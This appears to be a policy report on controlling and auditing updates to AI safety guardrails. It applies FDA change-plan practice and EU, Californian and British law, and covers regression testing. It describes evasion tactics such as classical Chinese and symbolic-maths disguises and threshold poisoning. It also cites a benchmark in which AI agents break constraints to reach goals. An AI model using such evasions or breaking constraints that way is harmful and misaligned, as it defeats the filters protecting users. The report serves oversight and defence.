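Fibresolve is software that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a plan for updating it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. The original version used only the scan. The new version adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When that information is missing, the new version uses the original model.

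The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is no more than a fixed margin worse than the old one. The margin here was ten percentage points, so to pass, the whole confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) had to lie above −10 points.

| | Original | Update | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
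|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed on both measures. It has not been shown to be better than the original, because both intervals include zero, but the plan did not require that.

The margin deserves more attention than the result. It was set to rule out a fall in sensitivity from 41% to 31%, at which point the software would miss about a quarter of the cases it used to find. For a guardrail that blocks 90% of harmful requests, a ten-point margin would allow the share it misses to almost double, from 10% to nearly 20%. A customer told only that an update was "non-inferior under an authorised plan" learns very little about how much worse the guardrail might have become.

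### Automatic and local changes

The manufacturer has to state whether each change will be made manually or automatically. A change is manual if a person reviews or decides something before the update goes live, and automatic (sometimes called continuous learning) if software does everything. FDA accepts plans for automatic changes in principle, but regards them as more complex. It advises manufacturers to limit how far such updates can go and to discuss them with the agency before applying.

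The plan must also distinguish global changes, which reach every device in the same form, from local changes, which adapt the device to one hospital or patient. In the FDA's example, software that recommends ventilator settings is retrained for patients with a particular condition, and the manufacturer installs the new version only at the relevant sites. For local changes, the plan must specify which local conditions justify a difference. A guardrail that learns from each customer's traffic would also change locally. After a few months, 200 customers could be running 200 different guardrails, and a test of one would be poor evidence about the others.

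There seems to be no published count of plans that allow automatic updates, but the number is probably very small. Speakers at a 2025 conference said that all of the more than 1,000 AI devices authorised by then used locked algorithms, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025). The number of authorised devices had passed 1,500 by June 2026, and *AEGIS* still describes marketed AI devices as generally locked after authorisation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn autonomously. The medical scheme therefore offers experience with occasional updates that people review, but almost none with a guardrail like AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself on any prompt that looks unfamiliar.

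### What happens outside the plan

A manufacturer can depart from its plan by making an unlisted change or by making a listed change in the wrong way. The FDA gives hypothetical examples of both. In one, the manufacturer of software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays trains it on the same images to detect a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer must apply again because the plan did not mention it.

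In another case, the maker of the ventilator software retrains it as planned but can't obtain the protocol's reference standard (the agreed method of establishing the right answer), so it uses a different one. The maker then has to apply again, even though the change was on the list and even if the new version is excellent.

If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law. It is then illegal to ship the device across state lines, and the FDA can seek to seize it or ask a court for an injunction. Manufacturers may skip a planned change or submit a new application for it instead. A device can have only one authorised version of its plan at a time, and the FDA expects most amendments to the plan to require a new application.

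This makes the plan binding. If a manufacturer could loosen its acceptance criteria whenever an update failed them, the criteria would not protect anyone.

### Few manufacturers use plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan.

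The researchers also checked the public documents for four elements of each plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the documents included a list of modifications for 90% of plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a user notification plan for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four appeared for 72% of plans, so a plan with a public impact assessment almost always had the other three as well. Among devices with a notification plan, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and 33% on messages in the software itself.

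However, it is easy to report that a protocol exists without describing it fully. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* scored the public documents for 34 radiology devices on an eight-point scale. The scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. For nine of the 34 devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the discrepancy by hand.

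It isn't clear why uptake is so low. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that other, unidentified barriers remain. One likely barrier is the work involved, since Morgan Lewis notes that a plan takes more initial effort than an ordinary application. That effort is worthwhile only if the manufacturer later makes several of the planned changes. Use may be growing, since in 2025 alone the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 radiology devices that have plans.

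### Britain, Canada and the EU

In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published joint principles for such plans. Under these principles, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, planned changes should be clearly defined and verifiable. The principles describe good practice and do not themselves authorise any change to a device.

The EU's medical-device law has no equivalent of the American plan yet. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write that a significant update can trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads manufacturers to sell a version that never changes. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding change plans to the law, and the proposal was still going through the legislature in August 2026. The EU's separate AI Act already provides for changes planned in advance.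 Freyer and colleagues welcome the Commission's proposal but point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies.

### A change plan for a guardrail

The following plan applies the FDA's structure to a hypothetical guardrail that blocked 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones in its original tests. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Content |
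|---|---|
| Guardrail covered | Version 1.0, for English and Chinese text, under policy 1.0, which lists ten categories of harm |
| Permitted changes | **Retraining** on new wordings of the ten listed harms. **Threshold** moves within the range 0.45 to 0.55 (now 0.50). **Temporary rules** that block a confirmed attack for up to 72 hours |
| Triggers | Retraining: 30 confirmed examples of a new attack. Threshold: a false positive rate outside 0.75% to 1.25% in a weekly labelled sample. Temporary rule: one confirmed attack that produces seriously harmful output |
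| Labels and test data | Two reviewers label each test item under policy 1.0 and a third settles disagreements. Developers cannot see the test items |
| Criteria for retraining and threshold changes | Block at least 3,553 of 4,000 harmful items, including at least 340 of the 400 in every category. Block at most 225 of 20,000 harmless items. After retraining, also block at least 85 of 100 unseen examples of the new attack |
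| Criterion for temporary rules | Block at most 20 more of the 20,000 harmless items than before |
| Failed updates | Record the result and its cause. Do not release. After two failures, a senior reviewer decides whether to continue |
| Release | All customers get the same version. Software may move the threshold. A named manager approves retrained versions and temporary rules |
| Notice to customers | The new version number, the kind of change and both error rates, at release. No attack wordings |
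| Monitoring | Reviewers check 1,000 random verdicts a day for a week. Return to the previous version if more than 20 in one day are wrongful blocks |
| Main risks | Forgetting old attacks, blocking a whole language or subject, and retraining that shifts scores relative to the threshold. Test the exact combination that will go live |
| Outside the plan | New categories of harm, languages or policy wording, images, a different type of model, a different labelling method, and any change to the plan |

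The odd-looking numbers allow for luck in the choice of test items. A guardrail that blocks a share p of n items has a true rate that is very likely above

p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. Blocking 3,553 of 4,000 gives p = 88.8% and a lower limit of 88.0%, so the developer can be fairly confident that the update has cost no more than two points. For harmless items, the calculation adds the margin instead of subtracting it. Blocking 225 of 20,000 gives a rate of 1.13% and an upper limit of 1.25%.

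In a hypothetical case, a new attack disguises harmful requests in classical Chinese. Staff confirm it and add a temporary rule within hours. They can use a lighter test because the rule only adds blocks, so it can't let through anything the guardrail already caught. Meanwhile, the developers retrain the guardrail. The new version blocks 3,640 harmful items, which is comfortably enough, but also 240 harmless ones. It fails because the upper limit calculated for its false positive rate is 1.33%, which is too high, although the measured rate of 1.2% looks acceptable. The developers record the failure, add harmless classical Chinese texts to the training data and try again. The second attempt blocks 3,628 harmful items and 212 harmless ones, so the manager can release it if it also passes the tests for each category and for the new attack.

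Next, a bank complains that the guardrail lets gambling requests through. The developers could use the same method to block them, and might get an equally good result. But gambling isn't one of the ten listed harms, so the update falls outside the plan, just as the collapsed-lung function did.

The threshold's range is a small example of the boundaries the FDA recommends for automatic changes. It also limits the attack in which Shire and Kim planted harmful prompts to raise the threshold, because software could raise it only to 0.55 and the test on 4,000 harmful items would still apply.

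### Diseases do not read the test results

The medical model relies on fairly stable conditions. A manufacturer collects test data that represents the device's intended patients, and can expect next year's patients to be broadly similar. Populations and scanners do change, which is why plans have triggers for retraining, but the appearance of lung disease does not change in response to a new version of Fibresolve. When a guardrail update blocks one wording, however, attackers look for another, so a test set of past attacks represents the traffic least likely to cause trouble next month.

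Attackers can also exploit the plan. If it is public, they know that 29 confirmed examples will not trigger retraining. If the guardrail learns from live traffic, they can supply some of its training data.

The scheme can handle part of this problem. FDA already asks manufacturers how they would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data. It also lets them leave confidential commercial information out of public documents, and a guardrail developer could likewise show the triggers to a certifier without publishing them. The protocol could require a fresh attack by human testers before each release, alongside the fixed tests. With these additions, a plan can give good assurance that an update did not damage what the guardrail could already do, but it can't guarantee any level of protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. In medicine, the same test results support both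 kinds of claim reasonably well, and this difference is the most serious weakness of the analogy.

### When a new harm is a new use

A strict reading of the FDA's rules would make plans nearly useless for some guardrails. Developers often update a guardrail because of a harm they had not thought of, and the collapsed-lung case suggests that every new category of harm would count as a new function. Two of the threats that Sangfor's update system handled, gambling and false claims about territory, would each have needed a new application.

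A developer could get around this by defining the intended use very broadly, such as "blocking content that the customer forbids". Every new category would then fall within the plan. But the approval would mean less, because it would rest on tests of ten categories, which are little evidence of how well the guardrail handles an eleventh. Sangfor's guardrail, for example, did badly on false territorial claims until its update.

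A better answer is to list likely categories before the guardrail covers them. The plan could name gambling as a future category and state how many harmful and harmless test items the developer must collect before switching that category on. Unforeseen categories would get a quick review limited to the new material, as long as the guardrail still passed the old tests. The FDA similarly focuses its review of amended plans on the parts that have changed most.

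Guardrails that read their policy as text, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, are harder to cover with such a plan. Their customers are supposed to write new policies, so changing categories is part of normal use. A plan could cover changes to the model and require tests on many different policies, including some the developers had not seen. Each customer would then be responsible for testing the wording of its own policies.

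### Updates within hours

The FDA's procedures were never meant for same-day fixes, so speed looks like an obvious problem. Fibresolve received authorisation in 2024, and its developers published the results of a single update in July 2026. Sangfor, by contrast, can finish an update round within a day.

An authorised plan does not in itself prevent a same-day release, because the regulator does its work beforehand and plays no part on the day of the update. Medical updates are slow largely because evidence about patients takes a long time to gather. In the Fibresolve study, for example, surgically removed tissue supported 94.7% of the diagnoses. A guardrail developer can run 24,000 stored test items in a small fraction of the time needed to collect such evidence.

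The rule on failed updates is harder to apply to guardrails. If an update to a medical device fails its tests, the manufacturer keeps the old version, which is as good as it was when the FDA approved it. When a guardrail update fails, the old version may have a hole that attackers are already using. Withholding an update because it wrongly blocks 1.3% of harmless requests could then do more harm than releasing it.

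The example plan includes temporary rules for this reason. With them, the developer doesn't have to choose between releasing a failed version and leaving the hole open. The 72-hour limit matters as much as the rules, because without it emergency fixes could pile up until most of the guardrail had never passed the full tests. If no narrow rule works, the operator can suspend the affected feature of the main model until an update passes.

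### Disputed labels

A medical test result is usually either right or wrong, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. But whether a story about a bomb-maker is harmful depends on a policy, and sensible people applying the same policy can disagree. If reviewers would disagree about 300 of 4,000 items, an acceptance criterion of 3,553 correct blocks is less precise than it looks.

In medicine, as with guardrails, experts can disagree about the right answer. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite studies in which experts who judged lung scans for signs of fibrosis reached a weighted kappa of only about 0.48 to 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. The FDA has had to deal with this uncertainty. It asks how many clinicians judged each case, what information they had, how they settled disagreements and how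 uncertain the final answer remains, and these questions also apply well to guardrails.

It also asks whether the device and the reference standard are likely to make the same mistakes. This question matters for guardrails too. For example, Sangfor's written boundary between harmful and harmless shapes what its guardrail learns, so a test that used the same boundary would count any errors caused by that boundary as correct.

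The ventilator case also supplies the rule that a change to the developer's labelling method falls outside the plan, even if the guardrail itself stays the same. Otherwise, the developer could make a failed update pass by relabelling the items the update got wrong.

Doctors can often settle a doubtful diagnosis later, through a biopsy or several years of follow-up, but no later observation will settle whether a borderline joke was hateful. In the plan for a guardrail, the developer can therefore promise good performance only as judged by particular reviewers applying a named policy, and the certificate should identify both the policy and the reviewers.

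### Who can refuse an update

A plan for future changes binds a medical-device manufacturer because the FDA can keep the device off the market. The agency reviews the plan's acceptance criteria before they are used, and a manufacturer that ignores them risks having its product seized. Usually no authority approves a guardrail before release, so a developer can write its own plan, set a generous margin in the acceptance criteria, and rewrite the plan after poor results.

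Contracts can replace some of this. A bank that buys a guardrail could make the change plan part of the agreement, with a right to refuse updates or leave without penalty if the developer departs from it. An independent certifier could hold a dated copy of the plan, check the test records, and withdraw its certificate if the developer loosened the criteria. Either arrangement would stop a developer from quietly changing the plan. But a small customer has little bargaining power, and a certifier that refuses too often may lose clients to a more lenient one. Neither arrangement can protect people who never signed the contract, such as the targets of a fraud that the guardrail should have blocked.

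Without a regulator, outsiders also need to see more of the plan. Patients can tolerate thin public summaries to some extent because FDA staff have read the full document. If nobody reviews a guardrail's full plan for customers, they have to judge the margins and triggers themselves, which a developer has good reason to hide from attackers. A certifier with full access could resolve this conflict if customers have reason to trust it.

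## What AI law requires when a safeguard changes

Laws in the EU and California can apply when a developer changes a guardrail after release. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. A developer's duties under the Act depend on what the guardrail protects, because the Act does not treat guardrails as a separate category.

### Which guardrails the EU regulates

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as sorting job applications. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I. Annex III does not list filtering chatbot traffic, so a company that sells a general-purpose filter probably has no high-risk duties for it. But a filter inside a recruitment tool is part of a high-risk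 system, so changing the filter changes that system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and redefined "safety component" as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. A filter that stops a medical device's chatbot from recommending a dangerous dose would probably qualify, but one that keeps the chatbot polite would not. The provider (the Act's term for the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the market) decides the intended purpose. However, calling the dose filter a convenience feature would not take it outside the definition, because its failure would still be dangerous.

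A guardrail can also be a safeguard on a general-purpose model, such as those behind Claude or ChatGPT. Providers of the most capable of these, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must assess and reduce the risks, often partly by using filters. This duty falls on the model's provider, not on a vendor that sells filters to banks.

### What applies in December 2026

Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

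| Rules | Start date | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | In force, but models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material and lack adequate safeguards | 2 December 2026 | In force |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Not yet |
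| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Not yet |

The Act's articles on reassessing and monitoring high-risk systems were not postponed, but they have no practical effect yet because the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed.

The postponement might also lead some providers to put off major improvements to their filters. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply to it stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

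### A ban that depends on the filter

The rule that took effect on 2 December addresses guardrails most directly. It prohibits providers from releasing a system whose purpose is to make the banned material. It also prohibits them from releasing one that foreseeably produces such material without significant technical modification, unless they have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct reported misuse. The European Union regulation's explanatory text lists prompt guardrails and content filters among possible safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

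A provider of an image generator could therefore breach the ban without changing anything. If users report a wording that gets past the filter, the provider has to take reasonable steps to correct the problem, and a filter that is never updated will eventually fall behind the state of the art. An update that weakens the filter too much could also breach the ban. Because the safeguards must "demonstrably" work, the provider needs test results for the version it is running. The ban doesn't require providers to report updates, so an authority would probably learn of a bad one from complaints or its own investigation.

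### When an update needs a new assessment

Before releasing a high-risk system, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new assessment after such a change.

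Article 43(4) also exempts systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider decided in advance how the system and its performance would change and recorded this in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation. AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself on unfamiliar prompts, would fit that description, although its developers would have to set limits on its performance without knowing which attacks it will face. A batch update that staff build and release would not fit, but it would not need the exemption if the provider had planned for it, because the definition of substantial modification already excludes planned changes.

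The arrangement resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plan, but for most Annex III uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It writes the plan, approves it and later decides whether an update fits. The EU test is also looser in one respect. Teaching a filter to recognise gambling would probably count as a new function under the FDA's approach. Under the EU test, the same update in a recruitment tool would not change the tool's purpose, so it would need a new assessment only if it was unplanned and affected compliance.

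CERRE, a Brussels research centre, applies the definition to hypothetical cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In one, an employer uses settings provided by the vendor to lower the cut-off for shortlisting job candidates. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the system. CERRE considers it unclear whether either change meets the definition. Both have close counterparts in guardrails. Changing a filter's threshold is much like changing the shortlist cut-off, and Shire and Kim found that replacing the main model could multiply a frozen filter's false positives.

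CERRE also describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms. The scoring system's provider updates it under a plan declared in advance. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but the alarms may become less reliable because they were validated on scores unlike the new ones. Guardrails can form similar chains. In Anthropic's newer design, one classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one, so updating the first changes which exchanges the second judges. A change plan for such a guardrail should require tests of the whole chain.

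A customer can also make a substantial modification, and then becomes the legal provider under Article 25. An employer that loosened a recruitment tool's filter far beyond what the vendor had assessed could become responsible for the tool's compliance. The vendor would then have to give the employer documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. A company that supplies a filter for someone else's high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide, and this agreement could require notice of updates. In June 2026 the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so most of these borderline cases had no official answer.

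### Feedback loops and monitoring

Article 15 requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a guardrail wrongly blocks requests in one dialect, and its developer adds every blocked request to the training data as an attack. The next version will block more requests in that dialect, which will add more mislabeled examples to the training data. Reviewers who can read the dialect would catch the error by checking a random sample of blocked requests. Article 15 also covers data poisoning, which includes planting harmful prompts among the harmless ones used to set a guardrail's blocking threshold.

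Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a high-risk system's performance for as long as it is in use. The Digital Omnibus dropped an earlier idea for a compulsory template so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisations. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This flexibility makes the choice of measures important, because a plan that tracked only a guardrail's refusal rate could miss a bad update.

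### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers of general-purpose models can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. According to the Digital Omnibus's explanatory text, following the Code does not create a presumption of compliance, so a provider could follow it and still be in breach. Some commentators write that the Code does create this presumption.

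Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a general account of how it assesses and reduces risks. It must reassess the Framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe the Framework is no longer adequate. The Code's examples of such grounds include a safeguard that has become, or is likely to become, "materially less effective". If the signatory revises the Framework, it must add a version number, a date and a changelog, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the revision.

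These version numbers apply to the Framework, not the filter. A Framework might state that classifiers screen requests about dangerous biology, and that statement would remain true even if the classifiers were retrained fifty times. The Code also sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the signatory is the first to judge whether a filter has weakened enough to matter.

Signatories must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points themselves, and the Code suggests basing them on things like time, computing power or user access. Making every filter update a trigger point would be an easy improvement, but the Code doesn't require it. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model and, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, before significantly updating an existing one.

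### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. The AI Office can require information, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Guardrails usually belong to the service around a model, so the AI Office's separate powers over AI systems also matter. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Office alone supervises most services built on a general-purpose model that the provider, or another company in the same group, developed. National authorities supervise most other services. The Office can inspect premises, demand explanations of a system and order a company to keep data and documents. An order to keep records could stop a company from deleting old versions of an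 updating guardrail, and their test results, during an investigation. If a company refuses an inspection or ignores an order to correct a problem, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover.

These powers are of limited use if officials do not know what to ask for. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code leaves providers to decide what is relevant enough to disclose. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. The decision makes the tests more likely to overstate the model's dangerous abilities than to miss them, which is a defensible choice between two errors. Setting a guardrail's threshold involves the same kind of choice, between missing attacks and wrongly blocking harmless requests. She proposes that the AI Office publish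 a standard list of such decisions for providers to fill in. For a guardrail, the list could include the current threshold, the reason for it and the date it last changed.

### California and Britain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, relies mainly on public disclosure. As enacted in 2025, it requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year. A developer that materially changes the framework must publish the new text and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial.

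SB 53, which has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, requires disclosure but no outside audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its reports must state how far outside evaluators were involved. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify the results. It lists the level of detail in the published frameworks among the questions California still has to settle. That level of detail will largely determine whether outsiders can see changes to guardrails. If a framework promises to block at least 90% of harmful requests on a named test, an update that takes the filter below that rate breaks a public promise. A framework that mentions only "robust classifiers" can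 stay the same after almost any update.

Britain has no comparable law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's framework. It recommends that the government close all ten, including the lack of legal powers to access models and halt their deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. The committee notes that this cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public assessment. The committee's recommendations do not bind the government, so for now no British public authority has to check a guardrail after an update.

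### A voluntary promise: Anthropic's policy

Companies also make commitments of their own. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" on models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The details may change as long as the protection is no weaker.

A fixed minimum is better than a general promise to stay safe, but this one is hard to apply. The original classifiers would probably do worse against today's attacks than they did when new. If Anthropic compared old and new versions on today's attacks, the minimum would fall as attackers improved. If it used only the original attacks, the comparison would not cover what attackers have learned since. An auditor should ask for both results. Anthropic writes that it cannot guarantee how its protections will hold up against attackers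 who keep adapting.

Anthropic reports changes to its safeguards in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It promises either to keep to the practices described in a report or to disclose noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. It also promises to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. This second promise does not cover temporary changes, and the policy does not define how long a temporary change can last. Disclosure can be slow, as when Anthropic disclosed the gap in its filtering of contractors' chats about four months after the gap ended.

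About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's procedures, but the review does not cover how well the safeguards work. An outside review of a Risk Report's substance is required only in certain cases, such as when the report covers extremely capable models and omits important information. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. The policy also changes often, with five versions between February and July 2026. Anthropic publishes each new version with a list of changes, which is more than the policy requires for changes to the classifiers.

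### A worked case: loosening the threshold

Suppose a laboratory runs a chat service on its own general-purpose model, which has systemic risk. A filter screens for requests about biological weapons. Like the guardrail in the first example, it blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and 99 of 9,900 harmless ones. Biology students complain, so in December 2026 the laboratory raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. The filter now blocks 40 of the harmless requests and 84 of the harmful ones.

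The laboratory could truthfully describe the change as a six-percentage-point drop in the true positive rate or as a 60% increase in harmful requests getting through, since the number missed rose from 10 to 16. Whether it has to disclose the change depends heavily on which description its staff find more natural.

| Rules | Who must be told | When | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Nobody, because a general chat service is not high-risk and the duties have not started | – | – |
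| Code of Practice | The AI Office, if the laboratory revises its Framework as a result | Within five business days of confirming the revision | The AI Office |
| SB 53 | The public, if the laboratory materially changes its published framework | Within 30 days | California's attorney general, who enforces the law |
| Britain | Nobody | – | The AI Security Institute, if the laboratory agrees |
| A voluntary policy like Anthropic's | Readers of the next Risk Report, if the change is noteworthy | Within about six months | An outside reviewer, in some cases |

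If the laboratory decides the change is immaterial and leaves its documents unchanged, it may not have to tell anyone. Customers would usually depend on their contracts for notice. But SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a laboratory that published the 90% figure would be unwise to leave it uncorrected.

If one of the missed requests contributes to serious harm, the laboratory would have to report the incident under the Code within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). It would then have to provide updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. California generally allows 15 days for the most serious incidents, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Code's reports must include the chain of events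 and the root cause, so they should reveal the new threshold, but only after the harm has occurred.

The AI Office could request the test results behind the change and evaluate the service itself without waiting for an incident. But an evaluation in January would measure the filter at a threshold of 0.7. To detect a loss, the Office would also need results at 0.5 for the same requests. The laboratory can easily restore the old threshold for such a test. If it had retrained the filter instead, the Office would need the old weights, and an order to preserve records could not recover them if the laboratory had already deleted them.

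## Testing one update for regressions

An auditor who can still run the old version of a guardrail can compare it with the new one on the same requests. The aim is to find regressions, which are losses that an update causes on something the earlier version handled. The work has five steps:

1. Assemble test sets that cover the new threat, every earlier threat, ordinary traffic, and harmless near-misses (harmless requests that look harmful).
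2. Fix the acceptance criteria.
3. Run the old and new versions on the same items.
4. Inspect the flips, the items on which the two verdicts differ.
5. Decide whether to release the update.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running such tests automatically after any change to the model or prompt templates and after major changes to the underlying documents. For a guardrail, any change that can alter a verdict, however small, should trigger the tests.

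### Better on average, worse on some items

A higher average score doesn't rule out regressions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared five pairs of successive open models in which the newer model's average accuracy was 4 to 20 percentage points higher. Every update still caused negative flips, items that the old version got right and the new version got wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, one old model gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, but its successor answered the howler monkey. On a set of short programming tasks, the old models each solved 121 to 296 tasks, and their successors each failed 17 to 40 of those.

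The same thing happens to models that judge text, which is closer to what a guardrail does. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how relevant a document is to a search. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite did better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the items that version 3.1 had judged correctly.

Safety doesn't reliably improve with each release either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) measured how often AI agents broke constraints to reach a goal, in nine pairs of older and newer models. The rate fell in five pairs and rose in four. The largest rises were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, but four of the nine changes were small enough to be due to chance. An overall rate can hide changes in opposite directions. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal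 LLMs* (2026), the success rate of text-only attacks fell by 4% from one generation of GPT models to the next, while the success rate of attacks with images rose by 18%.

Those studies compare whole models, and most guardrail updates are smaller. The closest evidence comes from *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026), which tested successive versions of small text classifiers. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% but made the classifier more sensitive to extra spaces, which should not change its answer. Among items that both versions classified correctly in their original form, the share still classified correctly with extra spaces fell from 69% to 45%. In a guardrail, a fault like that would let attackers through if they added spaces to their text. Across 81 comparisons, the paper's tool flagged 16 regressions. Most followed distillation, which trains a smaller model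 to imitate a larger one, and only one followed quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely.

### Assembling the test sets

The set for the new threat shows whether the update works, and the other sets show whether it made anything else worse. All the sets must be separate from the training data. Near-misses need a set of their own because they are too rare in ordinary traffic to reveal whether the guardrail has started blocking a whole subject.

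A test set for regressions must include items that the old version got right, because a negative flip can occur only on those items. A set made up entirely of the old version's mistakes can show improvements but no regressions, however bad the update is. Testers may be tempted to build such a set because those mistakes prompted the update. Ming and colleagues drew their sets for new threats from production traffic, using harmful items that Sangfor's guardrail had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. Random samples of traffic are an easy way to add items that the old version got right.

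*RADE* (2026) advises testing each update on both a persistent set of items and a fresh one. The persistent set makes results comparable across versions, while the fresh set includes recent kinds of traffic that the old items don't represent.

Labeling conversations takes more work than developers might expect. Mo and colleagues combined nine safety datasets into one benchmark and asked three language models to label each of its 32,460 conversations. The models disagreed on 12,327, and people had to settle those cases. More than a third of the harmful conversations belonged to several categories of harm, so an update aimed at one category can easily change verdicts in another.

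### Scores by version and threat

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, record results in a matrix with a row for each version of the model and a column for each task. The table gives Ming and colleagues' F1 scores for versions 0 to 6 of Sangfor's guardrail. Bold marks the first version trained on each threat. The last threat, symbolic maths, disguises harmful requests as systems of equations. The final column gives scores on OpenAI's public benchmark for general content moderation.

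| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial claims | Dangerous advice | Gambling | Role-play | Symbolic maths | OpenAI moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.68 | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 | 84.13 | 57.95 | 77.00 |
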